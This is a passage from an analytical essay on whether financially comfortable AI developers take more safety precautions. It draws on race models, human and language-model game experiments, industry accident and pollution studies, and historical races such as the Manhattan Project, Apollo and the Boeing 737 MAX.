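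A ceiling on the leader's monthly risk slows the leader mainly towards the end of the takeoff, when its systems are most capable. When Gan ignores the follower, the ceiling lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But with the follower racing, it raises the overall chance from 80% to 97%, because the follower catches up while capabilities are high, and the world then faces two dangerous programmes at once.

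## What does the poorer rival do, and how does that affect the leader?

A leader's safety margin depends partly on what its poorer rival does, and even a leader with money and time to spare has to guess what that will be. If the rival gives up, as laggards do in some ordinary research races, the leader is free to be careful. But waiting can become the riskier choice when the rival would release a dangerous system despite being behind.

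### When an outspent rival gambles

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states racing to deploy a technology that could harm both, and examine when a state would deploy it before learning how to limit the risks. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back unless it catches up. One that is both very hostile and fairly close to the leader cuts corners on safety, gambling for the advantage.

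A simplified example shows why both conditions matter. The payoffs are those of Armstrong and colleagues: 1 for a safe win, 1 − *e* for a rival's safe win and 0 for a disaster, with *e* for enmity. The laggard can deploy an unsafe version now, which wins with probability *w* and causes a disaster with probability *d*. Otherwise the gamble fails harmlessly and the leader wins safely. If the laggard waits, it catches up and wins safely with probability *c*, and the leader wins safely if it doesn't. Gambling is better for the laggard when

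*e* × (*w* + *d* − *c*) > *d*.

The table applies this to three laggards, each with a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it gambles.

| Laggard's position | Chance of winning by gambling | Chance of winning by waiting | Enmity above which it gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 5% | 10% | Never gambles |
| Within reach | 30% | 10% | 0.33 |
| Nearly level | 30% | 30% | Never gambles |

Funding can move a laggard down this table. A modest amount might bring a hopeless competitor close enough to start gambling, and a larger amount might make it patient again. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a narrower gap always makes the leader less safe. Stafford and colleagues find that the shared risk falls when a hostile, capable laggard catches up.

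A leader that expects the laggard to gamble will accept more risk itself. Suppose the leader has an enmity of 0.8 and could end the race today by deploying an unfinished version that would either work or cause a disaster. If it expects a laggard that is within reach to wait, waiting is worth 0.92 to the leader, so it would deploy today only if the risk of disaster were below 8%. If it expects the laggard to gamble, waiting is worth only 0.66, and it would accept any risk below 34%. Even a leader that didn't care who won would accept a risk of up to 10%, because the laggard's gamble would expose it to that much anyway.

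Safety research can backfire by leading a laggard to gamble. A laggard within reach that has an enmity of 0.3 waits when gambling carries a 10% risk of disaster. If research halves that risk, the laggard gambles, and the risk it creates rises from zero to 5%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and expect it when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest versions. A laggard with an enmity of 0.8 would gamble even at a 10% risk, so the same research would halve the risk from its gamble. A rich leader that publishes its safety research may therefore do more good when its rival is already gambling than when its rival is waiting.

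A laggard that gambles on an unsafe release is dangerous while still behind, unlike the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which adds no danger until it catches up. An AI model some months behind the best can do serious harm if its developer skips the safeguards. But the laggard has reason to gamble only if one bold deployment can win a prize. If AI is a race with no end point, an unsafe release may win the laggard some customers for a few months, which gives the leader much less reason to panic.

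### Knowing how close the rival is

In the models so far, the leader knows how far behind its rival is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes what competitors know. It also adds luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model, so the side with the better performance (capability minus safety) doesn't always win. In this version, a race is decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory very likely. Each side's capability reflects resources it already has, such as national income and military spending, so a gap in capability can stand for a gap in funding.

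When both sides can see the gap, the leader's safety level depends on how large the gap is. The safety levels below come from solving the model's equations for an enmity of 0.8. A level of 1 means there is no risk of disaster if the leader wins.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Leader's safety if a 0.1 performance advantage wins 62% of the time | Leader's safety if it wins 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|
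| None | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The leader feels less pressure when it learns that the rival is far behind, but reduces safety when it learns that the rival is level. Level competitors choose about a quarter as much safety in the more decisive race as in the less decisive one, because each gain in performance matters more.

If each side knows only its own capability, a strong competitor still chooses more safety than a weak one, since it can guess that it is probably ahead. But it can't respond to the rival it faces. Whether secrecy makes the race safer depends on how much a performance advantage raises the chance of winning. In a numerical example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, secrecy is safer if a 0.1 advantage in performance wins more than about 65% of the time. Below that level, openness is safer, because the safety gained when competitors see a wide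 gap outweighs the safety lost when they see a narrow one.

This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's model, which favors prompt disclosure because secrecy lets a firm break from a shared pace unnoticed. But their firms can respond to each other over time, so information helps them enforce restraint, whereas the states studied by Emery-Xu and colleagues choose their safety levels once and have no restraint to enforce.

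A leader may also mistakenly think it is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds by 1959. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States, the richer country, had been racing as though it were behind. They contrast this with the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957, which publicly revealed a close race and led President Eisenhower to give new priority to a delayed American satellite project. These cases illustrate their model but don't test it. The missile example does show that a leader can have slack without knowing it. AI developers may face a similar problem, since funding rounds are usually public but unreleased models aren't, and a developer may therefore know much more about its rival's money than about its rival's position.

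Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which carelessness by the loser, not just the winner, can cause a disaster, for instance during tests. Each side then bears more of the harm from the other's decisions and benefits less from its own caution. If neither side knows even its own capability and enmity is 0.8, both choose 40% less safety when the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's than when only the winner's counts. An outspent rival that keeps testing dangerous systems can therefore reduce the leader's safety margin even if it has little chance of winning.

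### People in a race for £2

For their race experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 volunteers online, of whom 340 completed the study. Each played a company competing against one other company. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth round each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

Each player earned 1 unit in a round if both moved safely, and 2 units if both moved unsafely. If only one moved unsafely, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The player who had travelled furthest at the end won another 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

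| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe moves after the first round |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the two higher risks, and added the 10% group later. The unsafe rate in that group was significantly higher than in the other two. People took the risk strikingly often even when it was plainly a bad bet. With a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always moved safely could each expect 59 units, while two who always moved unsafely could expect about 7.

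In a simple version of the analysis, the odds that a player made an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

Fernández Domingos and Han show the rates for players ahead and behind only in a chart, but their regression estimates translate into approximate percentages. Take a player who, when level, would move unsafely half the time:

| What both players did in the last round | Unsafe rate when one step ahead | Unsafe rate when one step behind |
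|---|---|---|
| Both moved safely | 43% | 57% |
| Both moved unsafely | 55% | 45% |

The first row fits the idea that falling behind makes people reckless, and the second goes against it. In the analysis that leaves out the interaction between position and the last moves, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to move unsafely, but this result was not statistically significant at the 5% level. An experiment that gave randomly chosen players a head start could separate the effect of a lead from the effect of the risk-taking that produced it. It could also give some players a bigger budget, which would come closer to testing the effect of capital.

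### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a team that included both experimenters had seven language models play the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares the models with the human volunteers over the first five rounds of two-player races. People moved unsafely 56% of the time. Among OpenAI's models, the rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Among Anthropic's, it was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. It was 73% to 83% for three of Google's Gemini models.

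They also ran races with three to five players, all controlled by the same model, and recorded each player's position before it moved. Some prompts described the company's executive as cautious or fond of risk.

| Model and prompt | Unsafe rate when first or tied for first | Unsafe rate in the middle | Unsafe rate when last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
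| GPT-5-nano, risk-loving executive | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-nano's leaders may have a low unsafe rate in the first row because of how leaders are counted, not because they eased off. Players tied for first count as leaders, so in a race where everyone moves safely, every player is a leader with a low unsafe rate. The pattern reverses with the risk-loving description. Pham and colleagues think this may be because the players that moved unsafely most often had got ahead. They found the same thing among the human volunteers, whose winners moved unsafely 16 percentage points more often than the losers.

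The prompt had a much larger effect than position. Across the models tested this way, changing the prompt's description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points. For people, willingness to gamble, measured before the race, had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs.

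### From players to companies

Neither experiment made one competitor richer than another. The setback also affected only the winner, and a loser kept its earnings however recklessly it had played. When the maximum risk was 90%, it was better to stay slightly behind a reckless opponent. An AI company would not be protected from a catastrophe caused by its rival, and that danger is what makes the leader hurry in the gambling example.

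Each volunteer also had two minutes to decide and could win about £2. At a company, executives, lawyers and investors all have a say in whether to delay a model, and some of them would lose a great deal by waiting. These differences could make companies more careful than the volunteers, who often made bad bets, or less careful, because the prize is so much bigger.

The tendency to copy a rival's last move is more likely to carry over to companies, because people behave similarly in many other repeated games. If companies do the same, a visible delay by the leader could make its rival more careful, which would offset part of what the leader gave up by waiting. A delay that nobody outside the company knows about would not have this effect. The results for language models are mainly relevant to companies that let AI agents make development decisions. For those companies, the instructions they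 give the agents may matter more than their position in the race.

### Predictions that facts can test

The models and experiments disagree enough for evidence from real companies to help choose between them:

- **Width of the lead.** If a lead makes developers careful, the leader should delay releases for longer when its rivals are further behind, and shorten its delays when they catch up. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts instead that a longer lead alone won't make a racing leader pause.
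- **The leader's cost of capital.** Under the acceleration hypothesis, cheaper money should raise a leader's orders for compute faster than its safety spending, and its delays should not lengthen. Greater patience alone is unlikely to change much. In Gan's main example, halving a lab's discount rate lowers the fall in hazard it requires for a month's delay only from 8.3% to about 7.9%.
- **The laggard's position.** If gambling rivals are what hurry a leader, it should release models sooner after new funding brings a hostile laggard within reach. It should be calmer when the laggard is hopelessly behind. If only the gap matters, the leader should be most hurried when the two are level.
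- **The source of funds.** Of two developers with equal budgets and leads, the one living on retained profit should delay more readily than the one that must soon raise money or repay debt. A developer that relies on venture capital should be more willing to delay just after a funding round than just before the next.
- **The perceived danger.** A leader that learns its own next model is more dangerous than it thought should wait longer, but in Gan's model only a high risk justifies giving up months of lead. Evidence that a rival's model is the more dangerous one should have the opposite effect and bring the leader's release forward.

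## Do financially comfortable firms spend more on safety?

Leading AI developers are few and publish little about their safety spending, so they are a poor first test of whether firms with more money take more precautions. Older industries are a better place to start, because governments have recorded plane crashes, workplace injuries and toxic emissions for decades.

### Having something to lose

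A court can't take more from a firm than the firm owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzes how this limit affects precautions. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might spend too little on the safe operation of a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

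Suppose an accident would cause 100 in harm, and a safety measure that costs 2 would cut its probability from 5% to 1%. The measure is worth buying because it prevents 4 in harm on average. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, but it can't pay more than its assets. A firm with assets of 40 would therefore save only 1.6 on average by buying the measure, so it doesn't. Only firms with assets above 50 do. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes the required precautions owes nothing, so any firm with assets above 40 buys the measure. Shavell shows more generally that under strict liability the poorest firms take no care, and that care then rises with assets.

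Shavell's poor firm may be able to afford the safety measure, unlike the firm in Holmstrom and Tirole's model that can't raise money for a delay. It skips the measure because it has too little to lose. A richer firm has more to lose, so it takes more care. That extra care serves the firm's own profit, so it isn't a safety margin, but it does make the firm safer.

In Shavell's model, care takes effort but doesn't reduce the firm's assets. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, finds that when care costs money, a firm at risk of bankruptcy may spend either too little or too much on it. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain why. If an accident bankrupts the firm, its victims take whatever is left, so the money it spent on care reduces what they receive. When the probability of an accident is *p*, a dollar of care costs the firm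 only 1 − *p* dollars on average.

For example, suppose a firm with assets of 100 has a 50% chance of causing 100 of harm. A measure that costs 10 and cuts the chance to 41% isn't worth buying from society's point of view, since it prevents only 9 of expected harm. But the firm buys it, because spending 10 leaves the firm with only 90 to lose, which lowers its own expected cost from 50 to 46.9.

Miceli and Segerson's equations imply that a firm overspends only if the assets it has left after paying for precautions would cover more than 1 − *p* of the harm, where *p* is the chance of an accident. If *p* is 10%, those assets would have to cover more than 90% of the harm. An AI catastrophe could cost far more than any developer owns, so the underspending Shavell described is the more likely problem. If a catastrophe would do $50 trillion of damage, a developer worth $1 trillion has ten times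 as much to lose as one worth $100 billion, but even the richer developer has no financial reason to care about 98% of the damage.

### Profits and plane crashes

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether airlines are safer when they earn more. They might not be, since passengers, employees and insurers all have reasons to penalise a dangerous airline, whatever its finances. She compared the yearly accidents of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margin (roughly, profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) the year before. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures.

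The relationship between profits and safety became stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own record, so lasting differences in management don't explain it. The correlation is probably causal, although something that changed over time, such as a new chief executive, could have affected both profits and safety.

The relationship seems to come mainly from smaller airlines. At the largest, profits had no clear effect on accidents. Accidents were too rare to establish this difference between large and small airlines, but the difference was clear in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. One extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer incidents at small airlines and slightly more incidents at large ones. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have had less trouble raising money, or that regulators may have supervised them more closely.

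Debt also affects safety differently at financially strong and weak airlines. *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997) explains that debt can improve safety by making investment more efficient, or reduce it by weakening the incentive to be careful. In the paper's accident data, the first effect was stronger at financially healthy airlines and the second at airlines in difficulty. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) describes the finding more narrowly, as some evidence that debt affected accidents only at airlines that owed more than they owned. Shavell's theory would predict this, because the owners of such an airline have nothing left to lose.

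### Windfalls and injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw's own study comes closer to identifying a cause. They matched government records of injuries at American workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the parent companies' financial accounts. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but that relationship disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw followed the same workplaces over time, so cash-rich companies may have been safer for some other reason.

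To separate the effect of money from such differences, Cohn and Wardlaw used three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- When credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, some companies happened to have large debts falling due.
- Swings in the oil price changed the cash that oil producers could spend on their other businesses.

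In each case they compared the affected workplaces with similar ones elsewhere. Injuries fell when cash came in and rose when it ran short. The estimates imply that increasing cash flow by one standard deviation, or about 15% of a company's assets, would reduce injuries by 8% to 12%. The actual changes in cash were smaller. The tax holiday freed up to about 4% of the affected companies' assets, and their injury rates fell by about 2.4%. Windfalls reduced injuries more at companies with more debt.

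The credit crisis is the weakest of the three tests, because injury rates at the two groups of workplaces were already following different trends before it began. The oil test covers only 19 affected companies. But a hidden factor could explain the results only if it produced the same pattern in all three cases. Cohn and Wardlaw also discuss a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe that found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. That study used a small sample and counted violations rather than injuries.

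Companies pay for many of these injuries themselves, through lost working time, lawsuits and higher wages for dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw find that a company's market value is 6.1% lower when its injury rate is one standard deviation higher, although bad management could cause both. If the injuries do lower the value, companies short of cash were putting off precautions that would have paid for themselves. The windfalls would then be evidence that money helps companies take profitable precautions, but not that rich companies give up profit for safety.

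Lenders can make the shortage worse. When a company breaks the conditions of a loan, its creditors gain more control over how it operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that the resulting pressure to cut costs makes workplaces more dangerous.

### When the harm falls on the neighbours

Workers can demand higher pay for a dangerous job, but people who live near a factory have no similar way to bargain with its owner. Pollution is a closer parallel to AI than workplace safety is, because much of the harm from AI could fall on outsiders.

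Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, studied toxic emissions by listed American companies from 1990 to 2014. To see how access to money affected emissions, they used the same tax holiday, changes in the value of companies' property (which affect how much they can borrow), and temporary rises in share prices (which made it easier to sell new shares). When money became easier to obtain, emissions fell by 8% to 18%, about 14% on average.

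Other studies have found the same effect using different events. Goetz (2018), in *Financial constraints and corporate environmental responsibility*, used a change in American monetary policy that eased financing for some companies more than others. Factories cut their toxic emissions and were more likely to adopt measures to reduce pollution when their parent companies benefited more. Gong and Wang (2023), in *Access to Debt and Corporate Environmental Performance*, found that emissions also fell after state laws made borrowing easier. *Environmental Performance and Financial Constraints in Emerging Markets* reports a similar pattern across 24 countries, but only as a correlation, which may arise because investors offer better terms to cleaner companies.

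These findings support the slack hypothesis more directly than the injury studies do, since outsiders bear most of the harm from pollution. But fear of penalties explains much of where companies spent the money. Xu and Kim found that companies concentrated their clean-up spending in areas that failed national air standards, where regulators were stricter, and cut it elsewhere. Small polluters, which regulators watch less closely, responded more to a shortage of money than large ones did. Money also had a larger effect where enforcement and outside monitoring were weaker. In a lightly regulated industry like AI, a shortage of capital could therefore do more damage than it does in manufacturing.

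Xu and Kim cite an official estimate that each dollar companies cut from pollution control costs society $60. If that is roughly right, even companies with plenty of money were spending far too little on it. Easier financing reduced the harm but didn't make companies treat it as their own.

### When it pays to hurry

The windfalls in these studies gave companies more money without making it more profitable to work faster. An AI boom does both, since it attracts investment and makes each month of progress more valuable. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separates the two effects in American metal mining.

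Charles and colleagues followed mines from 1983 to 2015, using world prices for 16 metal commodities. A higher price gives a mine more money for safety equipment, but it also raises the value of the output lost during training or repairs. To isolate the effect of money, they looked at companies that mine several metals. If the price of silver rises, such a company can pass some of the extra cash to its gold mine, while the gold is worth no more than before.

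| What rises by 10% | Approximate change in the mine's injury rate |
|---|---|
| Price of the mine's own metal, all mines | +1.5% |
| Price of its own metal, if its owner has no other mine | +0.7% |
| Price of its own metal, if its owner has several mines | +1.6% |
| Average price of other metals its owner mines | −0.2% |

Having more money made mines safer, but the reward for working faster increased the danger by more. Inspectors also found about 1.3% more safety violations after a 10% rise in the price of a mine's output. Longer hours don't explain the rise in injuries, because the injury rates already account for hours worked. Inexperienced recruits don't fully explain it, since injuries also rose among workers who had been at the mine for more than six months.

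The last row can't be compared with the others dollar for dollar, because Charles and colleagues don't observe how much cash each mine received. The difference between the second and third rows also narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level. But we would expect such a difference if mines with richer owners already had enough money for safety, so that a higher price mostly gave them a reason to hurry. A well-funded AI leader may be in the same position.

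### Managers with a target to hit

Managers can also cut back on safety to meet a financial target, even at a company that isn't short of money. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The sample covered 868 firms, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured or became ill at the companies that just met or narrowly beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others. After adjusting for other differences, the rate was 5% to 15% higher in the first group.

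The companies that narrowly met their forecasts also gave their employees more work and made unusual cuts in spending that managers could easily postpone. Narrowly missing a forecast can be expensive. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% after its profit per share came in one cent below expectations. The study shows only a correlation, because companies don't land just above a forecast at random. But a shortage of money alone can't explain why companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries.

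BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports a similar pattern in a study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's performance differed from its profit goal, in either direction. This fits poorly with Rose's finding that accidents fall steadily as profits rise. Managers of airlines far below their target may have given up on reaching it, whereas those close to it can still get there by spending less on maintenance or training.

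*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal supervision is weak. Analysts may therefore discourage careless management in general, while pressure to meet their forecasts encourages it near the end of a quarter. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a forecast might be a promised launch date or the revenue it needs to show before a funding round.

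### Can a firm have too much slack?

Slack may help only up to a point. *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1996) studied 264 departments of two multinational companies and found that innovation first rose with slack and then fell. Some slack let departments experiment, but a lot of it made them less disciplined about which projects to continue. *The relationship between organizational slack and innovation* (Mousa and Chowdhury, 2014) found a similar relationship between financial slack and research spending at listed American companies from 1993 to 2011.

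These studies measure innovation and research, not precaution, and their implications for safety are mixed. A moderately comfortable AI developer might use its slack to experiment with new capabilities, as the acceleration hypothesis predicts. A very comfortable one might waste money and progress more slowly, which could lower the risk without anyone choosing to be careful. But the same lack of discipline could also weaken its safety research.

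### From factories to AI developers

Airlines and factories have accidents often enough for outsiders to learn from them. Even with nearly a thousand accidents in her data, Rose's basic estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so customers and investors can't easily tell whether a developer's precautions work. A developer that spends heavily to prevent a catastrophe may therefore get little commercial reward for it.

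The lack of a record also weakens two remedies for the liability problem, the first of which is insurance. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2004), Shavell explains that requiring firms to buy liability insurance tends to make them more careful if insurers can observe their level of care, but weakens their incentive to be careful if insurers can't. An insurer could check whether an AI developer had tested a model, but it would have trouble working out how much the tests reduced the chance of a catastrophe, and so how much to cut the premium.

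The second remedy, the negligence rule, encourages care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does, but courts need to know which precautions to require. Without good evidence of what works, they may adopt existing industry practice as the standard. A rich leader that meets this standard would have no further legal reason to use its slack for safety.

Evidence from ordinary industries is stronger that poor firms skimp on safety than that rich firms take extra precautions. Money had the clearest effects among small airlines, small polluters and companies with heavy debts. If AI developers behave similarly, another $10 billion would buy more safety at a laggard that can barely pay its bills than at a leader that already has plenty of money. But it might also bring the laggard closer to the leader and intensify the race, a risk that doesn't arise in the same way when small airlines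 or polluters get more money.

The source of a leader's money may also matter. A developer with profits from an unrelated business is like the gold mine whose owner also sells silver, and the extra money should make it slightly safer. A developer whose funding grows because investors expect more from AI is like a gold mine when the price of gold rises. It can afford more precautions, but each month of delay also costs it more.

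## What did well-funded leaders do in earlier technology races?

Five earlier technology races resemble AI development more closely than most airlines, factories and mines do: the races to build an atomic bomb, reach the Moon, sell a fuel-efficient small airliner, run driverless taxis and make a Covid-19 vaccine. In each, at least one competitor had plenty of money and a reason to hurry. Most airlines, factories and mines gain little from being first, so we can't learn from their accident records how competitors behave in a race.

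### The atomic bomb

The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, while Germany spent roughly a thousandth as much on nuclear research. American officials used the money mainly to save time. They didn't know which way of producing uranium or plutonium for a bomb would work best, so they paid for several at once and started building the factories before scientists had finished the research.

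The Americans' lead over Germany in the race to build an atomic bomb was much wider than they realised. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never turned their research into an industrial programme. But the Americans kept fearing that the German physicist Werner Heisenberg would build one first, so General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered the Alsos Mission to find out how far the Germans had got.

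In November 1944, the Alsos mission captured papers in Strasbourg that Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific head, later described as "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his observation that the discovery came eight months before the first American test.

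The Manhattan Project did not slow down when Germany no longer seemed to be building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason at the end of 1944, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The United States was still fighting Japan, and officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The project tested the first bomb on July 16, 1945, the day before the Potsdam conference opened, because President Truman wanted the result before he negotiated with Stalin. The Army didn't warn people living nearby about the fallout.

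This fits Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that a longer lead won't make a racing leader pause while further progress is still beneficial. It is weaker evidence against the slack hypothesis, because waiting wasn't clearly the cautious choice. Many people died each month the war continued, and officials hoped the bomb would end it.

The project's precautions did not grow with its lead either. In 1942, when the Americans thought Germany might be ahead, physicists still took the time to calculate whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. In August 1945, days after Japan announced its surrender, a Los Alamos physicist working alone at night dropped a brick onto an experiment with a plutonium core and received a fatal dose of radiation. A colleague died the next year after an accident with the same core. By then nobody was close behind, and safer procedures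 would have taken very little extra time or money.

The United States later made the opposite mistake and overestimated its lead. In a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, Houghton describes a consensus that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb before 1953. The Soviets tested one in 1949. If the United States had planned in 1945 to use six years of this supposed eight-year lead for caution, the Soviet Union would have caught up after four years.

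### The race to the Moon

The United States was also the richer side in the Moon race. Apollo cost about $25 billion. Soviet spending is hard to convert into dollars, but it was a fraction of that, and competing design bureaus shared it. The Soviet government approved a landing programme only in 1964, three years after President Kennedy announced the American one.

Apollo fell behind schedule despite all this money. *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, from a NASA history of the launch site, describes a review of North American Aviation, the contractor that built the spacecraft. NASA ordered the review because of the company's "continual failure" to make the progress Apollo required. The reviewers found the spacecraft and one stage of the rocket behind schedule.

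On January 27, 1967, a fire broke out in an Apollo capsule during a launch-pad rehearsal and killed three astronauts. The capsule contained pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and rescuers took about five minutes to open the hatches. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, and no fire or medical teams were standing by. A congressional committee's report, published by NASA, found no adequate explanation for this. Officials told the committee only that they thought they had eliminated every source of ignition.

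NASA could easily have afforded a fire crew, but its officials didn't think the test needed one. A bigger budget would not have corrected that judgment.

NASA slowed down after the fire. *Chariots for Apollo*, the agency's history of the spacecraft, recounts that the deputy administrator scrapped all official schedules for crewed flights within weeks. By June 1967 George Low, who ran the spacecraft programme, expected full recovery to take more than 14 months even if everything went perfectly. NASA replaced flammable materials, fitted a quick-opening hatch and required a strict review board to approve every proposed change. Its next crew flew in October 1968, almost 21 months after the fire. NASA kept testing the Saturn V rocket without crews in the meantime, so the pause delayed the landing by less than its full length.

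The pause seemed risky at the time. NZPA-Reuter's *Apollo Disaster*, a news report from April 10, 1967, warned that the United States might have lost first place because of defects in the spacecraft.

Less than two weeks later, the Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 with Vladimir Komarov aboard. All three uncrewed tests of the new spacecraft had gone wrong, and engineers knew of faults they hadn't fixed. A solar panel failed to open in orbit, the parachute failed during the descent, and Komarov died.

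The Soviets also took a shortcut with the N1, the giant rocket meant to carry cosmonauts to the Moon. Its first stage had 30 engines, but they saved money and time by not building a stand to test-fire the complete stage. Instead, they tested samples of the engines and used launches to find out how all 30 ran together. All four launches, between 1969 and 1972, failed before the first stage finished burning. NASA fired every Saturn V first stage on the ground before launching it, and none of the 13 that flew failed.

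The rockets are the best evidence from the space race that more money leads to more precaution. The United States, the richer side, built an expensive test stand, and the Soviet Union went without one. The accidents are less clear evidence, because the two programmes behaved similarly. Both cut corners before their fatal accidents, and both then stopped flying crews, the Soviet Union for 18 months and NASA for slightly longer.

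NASA's precautions also served its goal of reaching the Moon. Its accident board wrote in *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* that reliability was "a requirement common to both safety and mission success". NASA could not reach the Moon with a capsule that burned on the launch pad, so it needed some of the redesign to win the race, and only the changes beyond that were a safety margin.

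After the fire, a close rival could still hurry NASA. The Saturn V shook violently on its second test flight, in April 1968, and two of its engines shut down early. That summer the lunar module was late, and American intelligence suggested that the Soviets might soon send cosmonauts around the Moon. NASA tested fixes for the rocket's faults on the ground, then put a crew on the next Saturn V flight, Apollo 8, which went into lunar orbit that December. Apollo 8 carried no lunar module, so its crew lacked the spare engine and supplies that later saved the crew of Apollo 13.

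### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing had dominated the market for small airliners for decades with its 737. In December 2010 its rival Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing model with new engines that would use up to 15% less fuel.

Boeing reacted calmly at first, and in January 2011 the head of its airliner business told employees that the company would probably design an entirely new plane for the end of the decade. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing changed its mind that spring after learning in a telephone call that American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade, was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By the end of August Boeing had launched the MAX, a 737 with new engines, and had commitments for 496 of them.

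An industry analyst estimated at the time that the new engines would cost about $3 billion and a new plane about $10 billion. Boeing had fallen behind in this part of the market, and although it could have raised the larger sum, no amount of money would have produced a new plane in time for American Airlines.

The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The plane had two sensors to measure the angle of its wings to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. One engineer questioned this in 2015, and others raised concerns about repeated activations. Boeing also designed the MAX so that pilots of older 737s could fly it without simulator training, which airlines did not want to pay for. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, managers put countdown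 clocks in conference rooms to keep the programme on schedule.

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. In both cases a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

Boeing was returning money to shareholders while it developed the plane. Between 2013 and 2019, it spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and another $17.4 billion on dividends, according to figures from the economist William Lazonick that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites. The buybacks alone were about six times the estimated extra cost of a new plane. Fortune reported that Boeing spent $15.7 billion on research and development for commercial airplanes over six years, compared with $43.4 billion on buybacks.

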